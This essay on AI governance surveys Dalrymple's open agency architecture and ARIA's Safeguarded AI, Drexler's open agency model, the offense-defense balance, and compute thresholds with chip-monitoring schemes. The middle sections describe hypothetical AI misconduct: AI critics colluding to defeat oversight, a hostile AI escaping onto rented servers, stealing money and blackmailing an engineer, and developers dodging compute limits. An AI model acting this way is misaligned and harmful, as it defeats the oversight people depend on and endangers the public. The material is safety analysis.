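# Open agency architecture and the developers who do not adopt it

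## What open agency architecture is and why outside developers matter to it

Open agency architecture is a proposal for using very capable AI systems without having to trust them. An AI may work out a plan, but nobody carries it out until people have agreed on the harms it must avoid and a separate system has checked a mathematical proof that the risk of those harms is low enough. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher writing as davidad, published the first version in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He took the name and many of the broad ideas from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. In 2024 the proposal became Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

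The check applies only to AI that someone submits to it. Other companies, governments or groups may build equally capable systems and skip it. If agreement and good defences are enough to deal with these outside developers, the plan can remain voluntary. Otherwise, somebody has to police everyone who builds advanced AI, which makes the plan a proposal about political power as much as engineering.

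### How the gatekeeper works

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment. Keeping Britain's grid in balance cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Suppose the grid's operator wants an AI to do this balancing.

Engineers begin by writing a mathematical description of the grid, with AI systems doing much of the drafting. This world model must predict the effects of the controller's actions. It covers power stations, lines, weather and demand, along with anything outside the grid that could matter. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of an epidemic, in which a lockdown changes the pattern of demand. Where nobody can put a probability on some behaviour, such as how a city's households will react to a warning, the model can include a set of possible reactions, and any later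 proof must hold for all of them. Human experts audit the model because an error in it would carry through every later stage.

The people affected then decide what counts as harm. They write a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how much risk of them is tolerable. Dalrymple's sample specification compares the controller with an AI that does nothing. In words, it has this form:

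P(someone suffers harm when the AI acts, but would not have if it had done nothing) ≤ p

where p is the bound that the stakeholders have agreed on.

An AI starts looking for a way to run the grid only at this stage. One system trains a controller inside the model until it balances supply and demand cheaply. Another searches for a proof that this controller stays within the bound. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), Ammann concedes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable. She looks instead to certificates, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies the property in question. A classic certificate is a quantity that can only fall as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding such a quantity shows that the system will settle.

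Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. It therefore matters little if the AI that searched for the proof is opaque or even devious, because a faulty proof fails the check. If the proof passes and the people responsible approve, the controller takes over the switches. Monitoring software continues to compare the sensor readings with the model's predictions. If they diverge, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has a stronger guarantee. Dalrymple uses the term "gatekeeper" for the part of the system that lets an AI act only on these terms.

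The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand and a step of five minutes, this lower bound falls to roughly 90 per cent after 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days. That is poor for a national grid, and it helps explain why their paper suggests approving systems for a limited period and verifying them again before they continue. Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them.

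### From a plan for the world to a research programme

Dalrymple's original 2022 proposal went well beyond power grids. It aimed at an AI that would help to "end the acute risk period", the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The proposal separated modelling, planning and acting. AI "modellers" would build the world model, and "elicitors" would help people express their wishes in its formal language. A planning system would search for policies while a verified simulator looked for ways each could fail. A "bargaining solver" would calculate each policy's value to each stakeholder and select one for which no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Human representatives would then read reports on the chosen policy and on where the world was heading without it, and decide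 collectively whether to go ahead.

A grid has known parts and a long engineering record. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explainer that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie judged that building a model good enough for this larger purpose would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history. They could not tell how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

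Outside developers were part of the problem from the start. In the discussion under his post, davidad described the goal as a defensive AI that would hold off dangerous AI until researchers had a deeper solution. Stakeholders would decide what the defensive AI did by choosing a pivotal process, a course of action carried out by many parties that ends the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie mention two candidates, "nanobots everywhere" and "a very persuasive chatbot". These are very different politically, because a chatbot that persuades developers to stop leaves them a choice, while nanobots spread across the planet might not.

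Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes a looser scheme than Dalrymple's. Various AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and further systems carry out limited tasks under budgets and audits. Drexler describes roles and relationships, and a single large model could in principle fill several roles. The scheme does not require a formal model of the world or a proof. Its safety comes from independent critics and small, reversible steps, which limit the damage an imperfect system can do. Dalrymple kept the separation of roles and added the requirement for a proof. Drexler also holds that containing dangerous AI does not require a world-dominating system, though it may require more human coordination than people can easily manage.

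By March 2024 Dalrymple had stopped using "OAA" as a proper name and was sending readers to the Safeguarded AI thesis. ARIA backed the programme with £59 million over four years, and The Next Web (2024) reported in April that the agency wanted a working demonstration in one domain, with grid balancing among the candidates. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and its emphasis has moved under her towards making society's infrastructure harder to attack.

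### What a proof leaves uncovered

Even if the model of the grid is accurate and the proof is sound, an outside developer's AI could break into the software at several substations and black out a city. The proof would still be correct, because the specification counts only harm that the controller adds compared with doing nothing, and this blackout would have happened anyway. Dalrymple stated this restriction explicitly in the 2024 thesis, writing that safety specifications during the programme were to concentrate on harm arising "from within the system itself".

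Engineers could widen the model to include attackers and then prove that the grid keeps running under certain kinds of attack. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would protect only one grid, and only against the attacks the modellers had thought to describe. It would not restrain the attacker, who could target a hospital or a water company instead. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general point early on, writing that technical solutions are "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented", before returning to the engineering.

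ARIA often compares the assurance it wants with that of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The aviation comparison is misleading when applied to developers who do not adopt the architecture. An airline that skips its safety checks mostly endangers its own passengers, and people on certified aircraft stay about as safe as before. But if advanced AI can do damage on a global scale, certifying one system does not protect its users from an uncertified one.

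Outside developers threaten the plan in two ways. The more obvious is that a single developer could directly cause a catastrophe, either by attacking others on purpose or by losing control of its own system. How bad the catastrophe is would depend on what the developer's AI can do and on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending against the attack.

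The other threat is that gated AI may lose customers, even without malice or accident. Building models, agreeing on specifications and finding proofs all take time and money, and a controller that people can verify may perform worse than one they cannot. AI safety researchers call this a safety tax. On a £7 billion balancing bill, each extra percentage point of savings is worth £70 million a year, and an operator who sees a neighbour save that money with ungated AI will start to question whether the proof is worthwhile. Dalrymple says that the safety of a system does not matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives.

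Researchers disagree about how high the tax would be. Kolly and Segerie thought it would be high under the original plan, because the major laboratories would have had to stop building larger models for at least a year, and the plan could have failed quickly if they did not all agree. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the tax to shrink because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods, making the additional cost of checking each new system much lower. Their forecast relied on tools that had not yet been built, and it fits grids better than general-purpose assistants, whose possible harms are much harder to specify.

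A gate that is easy to adopt would ease the competition but do almost nothing to reduce the danger of direct attack, because someone who wants to do harm will not adopt the gate however easy it is. Strong defences may stop attacks while customers keep moving to the faster, unchecked product. This also increases the danger, since every user who gives up the gate adds to the number of ungated systems, one of which may do the damage.

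### Preventing, persuading, withstanding

Proposals for dealing with outside developers take three approaches. The first is to prevent them from building ungated AI at all, for instance by capping the computation anyone may use to train a model. The second is to persuade them to join by offering a less burdensome gate, a share of the gains, or evidence that their rivals are holding back too. The third is to accept that some outsiders will always exist and make the world able to withstand them, with verified software in power and water systems or DNA synthesis machines that cannot produce known pathogens.

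Proofs can help with persuasion because a rival can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties that states ratified partly because each side could verify what the other was doing. But a certificate shows only that a particular system meets its specification, not that its owner has no second system running elsewhere, so someone still has to look for hidden systems. Ammann adds that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof really belongs to the system in front of them, and that a proof's value depends on whether parties are willing to act on it.

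"Central authority" here means a body, or a bloc acting as one, that can both monitor all developers and compel those who have not consented. An agency that sees every training run but can only publish reports does not qualify, nor does a state that can punish any developer it catches but cannot find the rest.

A voluntary coalition cannot monitor developers who have not joined or enforce rules against them, though its members may agree to inspect and fine one another. davidad had something like this in mind when he wrote of an "implementation-adequate coalition", apparently one large enough to carry out the plan without including everybody. A treaty is firmer because it binds the states that ratify it and, through their laws, the companies on their territory. It becomes an instrument of central authority once its parties can monitor developers in states that stayed out and enforce its terms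 against them. A world government would have general powers over taxes, courts and armies. Central authority over AI could be far narrower, confined to one technology and exercised by two or three powerful states that otherwise leave everyone's institutions alone, though these limits might not reassure people outside those states.

Four questions help to place any proposal on this scale: who must join for it to work, who monitors, who can compel a developer that refuses, and what one successful outsider could do. The last question matters because a plan can be voluntary only if it still works when a few developers stay out.

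Without further measures, the gatekeeper would work only if every developer able to build catastrophically dangerous AI joined. Each operator monitors its own system, but nobody monitors the outsiders or has the power to compel them. One successful outsider could do as much harm as its AI's abilities and other people's defences allow.

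## Drexler's open agency model: safety without a dominant AI

Eric Drexler's version of open agency depends on the possibility that outside developers could build whatever they liked and still do little damage, in which case nobody would have to police them. He arrives at this possibility by objecting to how AI safety researchers have usually pictured the danger.

In the usual picture of AI risk, a single AI makes its own plans, perhaps in secret, and becomes strong enough to dominate the world. Preventing this is thought to require deploying another dominant AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that shares human goals and can suppress hostile competitors everywhere. This would centralize authority to an extreme degree, and people might get only one chance to set the system's goals.

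Drexler argues that one system need not do both the planning and the acting. Suppose a company wants to build a drug factory. One AI drafts ten designs in response to a prompt, and the company picks one. Another AI orders the steel, with a fixed budget and a deadline, and a third audits the spending. The AI buying steel does its job best by using fewer resources, so it has no obvious reason to accumulate money or power. If the managers change their minds, they can write a new prompt, whereas an AI with fixed goals might resist the change. Large organisations already divide their work roughly this way.

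This removes the need to get everything right in one all-powerful machine, but Drexler accepts that it does nothing by itself about people who organise their AI differently. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists among the risks of advanced AI services that they could empower bad actors and help people develop dangerous agents. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) adds that "stable AI safety requires stable defense": even a method for guaranteeing an AI's good behaviour would not be enough, because the people deploying AI might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious.

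In his 2023 post, Drexler says the world needs defensive systems that together make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve. A dominant AI would do this by shutting down its rivals. Drexler would instead leave them running and make sure that their attacks fail.

### Keeping the parts from colluding

Designing defences on that scale would take very capable AI, which might not be trustworthy. If the planners, critics and auditors in an open agency secretly cooperated, they would form a single dominant AI spread over several machines. Drexler has long worked on this problem, and recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish his answer.

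*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the 2019 report's answer, which is that collusion is easy among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly and observe each other's actions. It is hard among many systems with different training and opposed tasks, especially if they can exchange only certain kinds of message and have little information about their situation. A conspiracy is also fragile if a single defector can expose it.

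Drexler argues that good engineering tends to produce the second set of conditions anyway. A company that wants reliable answers will have several systems compete and others look for faults in their answers. It will often use fixed models that keep no memory from one problem to the next, so a critic cannot build up a history of exchanging favours with a planner.

The benefit of using several critics depends on how independent they are. Suppose ten critics examine a plan that hides something harmful, and each has an even chance of reporting it. If their failures are independent, the plan gets past all ten about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). If the ten are copies of one model, they may all miss the harm or all detect it but not report it, and the plan's chance of getting through could be close to one in two.

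Critics doubt that people could stop twenty AIs much cleverer than themselves from cooperating if all the AIs would gain by it. The AIs might not need to communicate, since each could predict what the others would do and cooperate on condition that they did the same. Drexler answers that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. He would treat several copies of a model as a single source of information, and he suggests rerunning a system from a saved state, with small changes, to check whether its account stays consistent.

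His reply shows that the approach is possible in principle, but an engineer would need to know more before relying on it. Dalrymple takes a middle position. He accepts that large, carefully designed groups of AIs can make collusion very unlikely, but he thinks two unconstrained systems set to argue against each other would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough.

The industry has not obviously moved towards the diversity that Drexler wanted. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* objects that he foresaw many AI services, combined like tools and businesses, whereas the field produced a few big laboratories with a few big models. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, in which Drexler draws together 27 of his articles, points instead to the spread of products built from several components. Both observations can be true, because a product may contain a planner,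 a critic and an auditor that all run on the same underlying model. Such a product looks like an open agency, but its components have little of the independence that makes collusion hard.

Diversity also makes the AI more expensive to run. In the discussion under Drexler's post, one supporter estimated that consulting enough separate systems would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware for each use. Another reader worried that an agency with people in it would be too slow to stop a hostile AI. The supporter answered that AI could also do the evaluating, using a model of human preferences, so that the whole process could run in real time. That would make the agency faster by removing people from the decisions they were supposed to control.

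### How defence is supposed to suffice

Drexler's case that an agency free of collusion can lead to a safe world relies on a longer argument about what rival powers will want once AI has made them vastly more productive. He calls such a world "hypercapable", meaning that people can design, build and deploy complicated things quickly and in enormous numbers.

Drexler starts with the motive for conflict. When resources are fixed, one country's gain is another's loss. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that if AI could multiply the total a thousandfold, getting 90 per cent rather than half would matter much less than making sure the growth happens at all.

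Drexler assumes here that each extra unit of wealth is worth less to those who already have a lot, and specifically that value rises with the logarithm of resources. A small calculation shows how much work this assumption does. Let two rivals each hold half of today's resources, so that each has 0.5, and let cooperation bring each of them 500. One of them considers grabbing 900 instead, with a probability q of failing and being left with 0.5. The gamble is worthwhile only if

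(1 − q) · ln 900 + q · ln 0.5 > ln 500

which requires q to be below about 8 per cent. A rival that valued resources in simple proportion would accept a risk of failure of up to 44 per cent. Abundance therefore calms rivals who want to live well. It has much less effect on a government that measures its success by how far ahead of its enemy it is.

Drexler argues that uncertainty strengthens the case for restraint. No country can be confident of winning an AI race, he says, because it cannot know how fast algorithms will improve, what its rival has developed in secret, or how a conflict between AI systems would go. He expects most of these doubts to last until it is too late to change course. A government that reads the 8 per cent figure and cannot rule out a much larger chance of failure has good reason to hold back.

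Drexler admits that abundance does not provide security, since a state may still fear its rival, and he turns to structured transparency to deal with this. Structured transparency means negotiated arrangements that let each side learn certain facts about the other while everything else stays secret. For example, two states might let an AI search the records of each other's weapons laboratories for signs of a planned attack. Software would black out unrelated secrets and limit the number and kind of questions, and both governments would have to consent before an inspector saw anything the AI had flagged.

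*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) also applies structured transparency within countries, where it would limit what a government's security services can find out about people and let others revoke their access. The purpose is to detect threats without creating power that officials can abuse. But a state does not need each resident's consent to watch for dangerous AI projects, so structured transparency can be compulsory for developers even when it is voluntary between states.

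In the last step, once rivals can check each other's intentions, they use their new productive capacity to deploy defensive systems so widely that attacking becomes pointless. Drexler calls the result defensive stability. He would prepare for it with war games inside sealed simulations, in which some AIs look for ways to destroy or seize power and others look for ways to stop them. He does not expect governments to agree to any of this soon, but analysts can work out the plans in advance, and leaders may turn to them when the existing policy has visibly failed.

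Most of this argument concerns states. Abundance and inspections may persuade two great powers to stop threatening each other, because both have a lot to lose. They would not dissuade a small group that wants a catastrophe, or an AI that has escaped its owners' control. The plan's only protection against these is its defensive systems, and whether they are enough depends on the offence-defence balance.

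When critics asked what would stop stronger and less careful AI from arriving soon afterwards, Drexler answered that defenders would be able to act first. They could gather very large physical resources in advance and restrict those available to future adversaries. Such restrictions are hard to reconcile with the rest of his model. Strengthening a power station leaves outside developers free, but withholding chips or energy from a developer who has agreed to nothing is coercive, and someone has to decide who counts as an adversary.

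### Defenders who obey the law

A few months before Drexler's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against relying on defence in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly everything that people can. Byrnes supposes that some developers have learned to control their AGIs and asks whether these would protect everyone from the uncontrolled ones. He doubts it, because the controlled AGIs have to obey the law and stay within limits set by cautious owners, and a few uncontrolled AGIs without those constraints may beat them.

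A company's AI might notice a hostile AI copying itself onto rented servers in another country. The hostile AI can steal money to rent more servers, blackmail an engineer and break into any computer it finds useful. The company's AI could perhaps stop it by breaking into the same servers, but that would be a crime. Instead, it would write a report, and the company's lawyers would call the police, who would ask a foreign government for help. The owners of other vulnerable computers would have to install a fix themselves, because the company has no right to impose one. Each of these restraints is reasonable, and an open agency adds more, since people must choose the plan and every component works within a limited task.

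The difference in willingness could widen as AI makes it possible to build more and faster. A ruthless actor might immediately turn everything it controls into weapons factories, while decent governments hesitate to put their economies on a war footing or upset the balance of power. Even if the defenders begin with far more resources, they may not be using those resources for defense when the attack comes.

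Attackers may also have the easier task. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs to find only one. If a thousand water companies each have a 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37 per cent. This counts against Drexler outside an agency, although the same arithmetic helps his case inside one, where a conspiracy fails if a single critic speaks up.

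The same problem then arises for every kind of weapon. A reply to *Six thoughts on AI safety* argues that optimists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must believe that aligned AIs can counter every dangerous technology in time. These include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and technologies not yet invented, and failing to counter any one of them would mean losing.

Defenders can address part of this problem by keeping local failures from spreading, since losing one water company is bad but does not end civilisation. Engineers can isolate systems from one another and keep spares, and software with a mathematical proof of correctness can remove whole classes of weakness. The many-to-one problem is worst for threats that multiply by themselves, such as a contagious disease, because a single successful attack may spread everywhere.

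The balance can also shift a long way towards defence. A comment on *The offense defense balance rarely changes* gives the example of public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over a network that an enemy is watching. Many people thought this was impossible until researchers invented it in the 1970s, and online commerce now depends on it, although attackers still get in through human mistakes. Defence may be harder in biology. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* reports that people in biosecurity often think their field favours attackers for now, though some hope new technology will reverse this.

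These examples make the dispute between Drexler and Byrnes partly a factual question about each technology. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* concludes that the argument that somebody must strike first and disable all rivals works only where attack is easier than defence. Where defence is as easy, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first. But the same essay points out that if people learned to defend against microscopic machines, an intelligent attacker would use something else. Defences that are good on average across many technologies would therefore be little comfort, since the attacker would choose the technology that is hardest to defend against.

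None of this shows that a dominant power would be safer. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which compares worlds with one centre of AI power and worlds with many, warns that ruthless people would compete to control a single global authority and that nobody outside it could check its mistakes. A nuclear-armed rival might attack first if it merely believed that one project was about to take over the world. The essay concedes that these dangers are hard to weigh against those of a world with many powerful AIs. Still, they weaken the argument that someone must take control because defence may fail.

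Byrnes's argument is strongest on permission. The defenders in Drexler's model may well have the first move and most of the resources, but they still need thousands of owners and governments to let them use these advantages before an attack has happened. Drexler conceded in 2023 that such coordination may be hard, and he has since added a role for pressure. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he suggests that a country's military build-up could give it leverage to make its adversaries recognise that cooperation is in their interest. This would coerce states into a bargain, but it would not affect a hidden laboratory.

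### Licensing the parts or letting the network grow

One way to strengthen the model is to make the division of labour compulsory. A variant from November 2023 would split advanced AI into specialised services for fields such as virology, rocketry and materials science. Each service would need official approval, and its developer would have to erase dangerous knowledge or reserve it for users with security clearance. Competition authorities would ensure that independent organisations built the different services.

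Ordinary users would reach these services through general language models, which anyone could develop or publish as long as the models were not trained on deep specialist knowledge. A developer might demonstrate this with approved training data and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The scheme is meant to prevent the misuse of AI and to keep any one company from controlling it.

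The proposal spreads ownership widely but leaves the power to approve with whoever issues the licences. That body decides which knowledge is too dangerous and who may have it, however many companies compete for licences. The proposal would also require someone to watch the world's computing hardware for unlicensed training, and it justifies this with Nick Bostrom's argument that some technologies may be too dangerous without global policing. If only one country adopted the scheme, it would be ordinary regulation and would not restrict foreign developers. To stop them as well, the licensing body would need to monitor every developer and compel those who refuse, which would make it a central authority even though no single AI dominates.

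The Gaia Network aims to attract participants without compulsion. Its designers admire Dalrymple's architecture but doubt that anyone could build its single formal model of the world from the top down. They propose a web of small models, each describing one part of the world and learning from local data. Several models may cover the same thing, and users choose the one that predicts best. Businesses would join because they find the forecasts useful.

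A prototype from the first half of 2023 applied this to land. Each node covered a particular plot, estimated its condition from satellite images and reports by people working there, and shared its findings with other nodes. The designers tried it with conservation projects in Colombia, where investors could use the assessments to decide what to fund. Lack of money had kept them from turning it into a product.

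The designers expect the network to help against outsiders once a large part of the economy runs through it, because a rogue AI that tried to gather resources secretly would then have fewer places to hide. This might catch an AI that has to buy things from members of the network, but it would do little about one that already has its own computers. There would also be no benefit until the network is very large, which could be after the danger has begun. The finished version is not entirely voluntary either. The designers compare its central decision-making systems to regulators, which could tell banks to change how they model risk and sometimes break up organisations by force.

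Drexler's own model works only if the states that control most advanced AI and infrastructure join, because they would have to build the defences and accept inspections. Individual developers may stay out. The participating states monitor one another within negotiated limits, and each watches for threats on its own territory. Each can compel its own residents, but nobody has a general power to compel developers elsewhere unless the defenders use their control of resources to do so. If the defences hold, one successful outsider could cause local damage. If it finds a self-spreading weapon that nobody can stop, it could cause a global catastrophe. Governments that suspected such a weapon existed would be under great pressure to start policing everyone who might build it.

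## The 2023 plan: worldwide compute limits and monitoring

Dalrymple acknowledged in 2023 that his own plan would need policing of this kind. That August he published *A list of core AI safety problems*, which sets out thirteen difficulties and how he hoped his architecture would deal with them. The eleventh is "Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first", perhaps after stealing it from a more careful developer. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. He answers most of the other problems with engineering, such as formal specifications and verified software. For this one he writes "Implement effectively-global Compute Thresholds" and adds "the necessary monitoring infrastructure". A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which rules or a ban apply.

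Researchers still use his list. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts current research agendas by the problems on it.

The thresholds also have to stop people who adopt the architecture from abusing it. In the discussion under the list, a reader worried about AI that drives people mad with propaganda. Dalrymple replied that the proof requirement should prevent accidental cases. But someone could give the world model a detailed account of how human brains respond to language, and the resulting plan would probably manipulate people. He assigned this danger to problem eleven as well.

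### Agreement without a world government

The third problem on the list is that pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities. Dalrymple agrees, and says the remedy is reasonable governance. He writes that this "does not mean creating one world government", but that the aims of a pivotal process must be "negotiated and agreed upon internationally". He is somewhat hopeful because dangerous AI seems, for now, to need large amounts of computing hardware, which states can control like other highly dangerous substances.

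This may not fit with thresholds that apply everywhere. Suppose most countries agree on a limit, but one with large data centres refuses because its leaders think the limit protects the lead of the countries that proposed it. If the others leave it alone, the threshold is not effectively global. If they cut off its chip supply or force it to admit inspectors, they are compelling a state that has not agreed to the limit.

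Neither measure requires a world government. The two passages are consistent if "agreed upon internationally" means that willing states agree and then pressure everyone else, but not if it means that every affected state has consented.

The word "effectively" makes the task easier, because a limit does not have to be part of every country's law if unwilling countries cannot get the hardware to break it. Very few companies can make that hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print them. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. A handful of governments could therefore impose a limit on most of the world without its agreement. "Central authority" here mostly means this power, which is much less than a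 world government would have.

Dalrymple intended the limits to hold until a defensive AI was ready. It is less clear what would happen to outside developers afterwards. One reader asked whether that AI would prevent catastrophes for all time or only for a while and, if only for a while, whether it would ban every powerful AI that human experts had not approved with a cryptographic key. Dalrymple replied, "Yes, it's the latter", which may confirm only that the protection would be temporary. But the reply also mentioned an Open Agency Keyholder Prize, which suggests that Dalrymple had the keys in mind. If so, the job of stopping unapproved AI would pass from governments to the gated AI.

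He had been more hopeful about voluntary adoption in December 2022. In *AI Neorealism*, he expected that developers could negotiate the adoption of a strategy that met his standard, even if it was not fully competitive. He wrote that strategies below that standard seemed to need "unrealistic governance victories". The worldwide compute limit in the 2023 plan, enforced by inspectors, would also be a considerable governance victory.

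### Two thresholds and a board of experts

Dalrymple's *Compute Thresholds* proposed the rules in July 2023, a month before the list, with two limits on computing power. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors must watch the training run. They use a fixed share of the run's computing budget to test the model for dangerous abilities at various points, and can pause the run if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. Inspectors must never have had a conflict of interest with the organisation they inspect.

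By default, the plan forbids training above the upper limit, called the Horizon threshold. For an exception, a supermajority of an international board of experts must find the safety case convincing, and the parties' representatives must agree unanimously.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, which would avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow the end of a pause. They would fall when somebody discovered how to train models with less computation. The board would have to vote on each reduction through a fast but formal procedure.

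The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Dalrymple would weight operations by the precision of their numbers, so that developers could not gain much by switching number formats. For example, an operation on 8-bit numbers would count as 1, and one on 16-bit numbers as 1.2.

He would also count the computation used to produce everything that goes into a model. His example is a model adapted from an earlier model, itself adapted from a third. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the three training runs used 8 × 10²⁵, 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP, each run is below the limit, but the final model counts as 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeds it. Without this rule, a developer could evade the limit by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

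The same rule applies to models that generated any of the training data, but this is harder to administer. A company that trains on text from a rival's model would need to know how much computation the rival used, and the rival has no reason to disclose that. Dalrymple exempts data that provably existed before September 2021, but a developer who wants newer text from the web would in principle have to work out which models generated it.

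The unanimity rule lets any party veto very large runs, which could include the training of the coalition's own defensive AI. This gives members strong protection against one another, but outsiders have no such protection. The July rules hardly mention outsiders because Dalrymple wrote the rules to prevent accidents during training. He left licensing, chip tracking and the verification of reported computation for later work, although these measures would reveal a developer who had not volunteered for inspection.

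### A consortium by 2029

Kolly and Segerie's explainer of April 2023 includes a roadmap for getting developers to take part. Academic experiments would begin in the third quarter of 2023 and projects inside AI companies in the fourth. The next step, which the roadmap calls "the critical thing", was a formal arrangement in which the laboratories would jointly agree to invest more in the architecture. The target date for this arrangement was late 2024 or 2025, with a final deadline of 2028. An international consortium would then build the system. It had to be a credible prospect by 2029, or people who favour rapid AI progress would experience the plan as a slowdown.

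Dalrymple thought the work would divide naturally among companies, because different laboratories were good at different parts of it. He likened the result to the International Space Station rather than the Manhattan Project. Setting up this collaboration would require introductions to chief executives, a public statement signed by famous researchers, and a worked-out method of bargaining between the participants.

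The roadmap only calls for laboratories to invest more in safer AI, which a company can do while still racing to build larger models. Kolly and Segerie thought a year-long halt to larger models was necessary, which is a far bigger request. The halt would last even longer if the simulated world needed a lot of computation.

Kolly and Segerie believed that building the world model would require AI close to human level, so the halt would also come at a difficult time. They thought this AI would have to be more capable than one that could write papers for a leading AI conference, which they regarded as roughly the point where AI could begin to improve itself. Companies would have to stop when they might be one step from winning, and any company that secretly continued would gain a year on the rest. Somebody would have to check that all of them had stopped, which would again require compute thresholds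 and inspectors.

In a later review, one of the explainer's two authors judged that the stage of laboratory commitments was "almost here", because ARIA had funded the research and well-known scientists had signed a joint paper. That is optimistic, since neither the funding nor the signatures commit a laboratory to anything. The reviewer also called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought". Dalrymple had put the chance of the architecture working in time at only about 30 per cent.

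### How inspectors could check a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed early design for the monitoring. A data centre training a beneficial model looks the same from outside as one training a dangerous model, and both may use identical chips. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what the chips have computed, and companies will want to provide it without revealing trade secrets.

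In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, which are the numbers that a model learns during training. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later choose chips at random and ask the developer to match every snapshot to a recorded run. They then check that repeating the recorded training would produce those weights. A snapshot that matches no record is evidence that the developer has hidden a run. Cryptographic fingerprints can stand in for the weights and data, so most of the details remain secret.

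Random inspection means that nobody has to examine every chip. If a fraction f of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and has used 1,000 of them for the run, so f is 1 per cent. Checking 300 chips would expose the run about 95 per cent of the time. But if the 1,000 chips are in a warehouse the inspectors do not know about, no sample will include them, however large.

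For this reason, Shavit adds a third part to the design, in which countries that produce chips would track each one through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Most later proposals contain something similar. Of eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations and five require owners to report how they use their computing power. Some proposals go further and have the chips enforce the rules. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous on-site verification.

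Shavit's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check how countries use them. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 have nuclear power. The treaty is a better precedent for inspection than for universal agreement, because three of the nine, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined. The world has so far lived with those exceptions because deterrence restrains states that have bombs, but it would not restrain an escaped AI.

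Shavit presents the design as a set of technical problems still to solve. In particular, inspectors need a way to show that no other plausible training record could have produced the same snapshot, even when a government's hackers are trying to deceive them.

Inspectors also cannot devote the same effort to every small group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting data centres with too few chips for a large training run. But developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so exempt data centres could together carry out a training run that the agreement forbids.

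### The chips that nobody can find

The American ban on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, is the closest thing to a compute limit already in force. Shavit says the US government acted partly because it feared the chips would be used to develop weapons or violate human rights. It had no way to prevent these uses while allowing harmless ones, so it blocked the sales altogether. Export controls show that a chip-producing country can impose limits on another country without its consent. They also show that a seller has little control over a chip after the sale, since a lawful buyer can resell it and a thief can take it in transit.

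Registering new chips would not locate the ones already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Epoch AI, a research organisation, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

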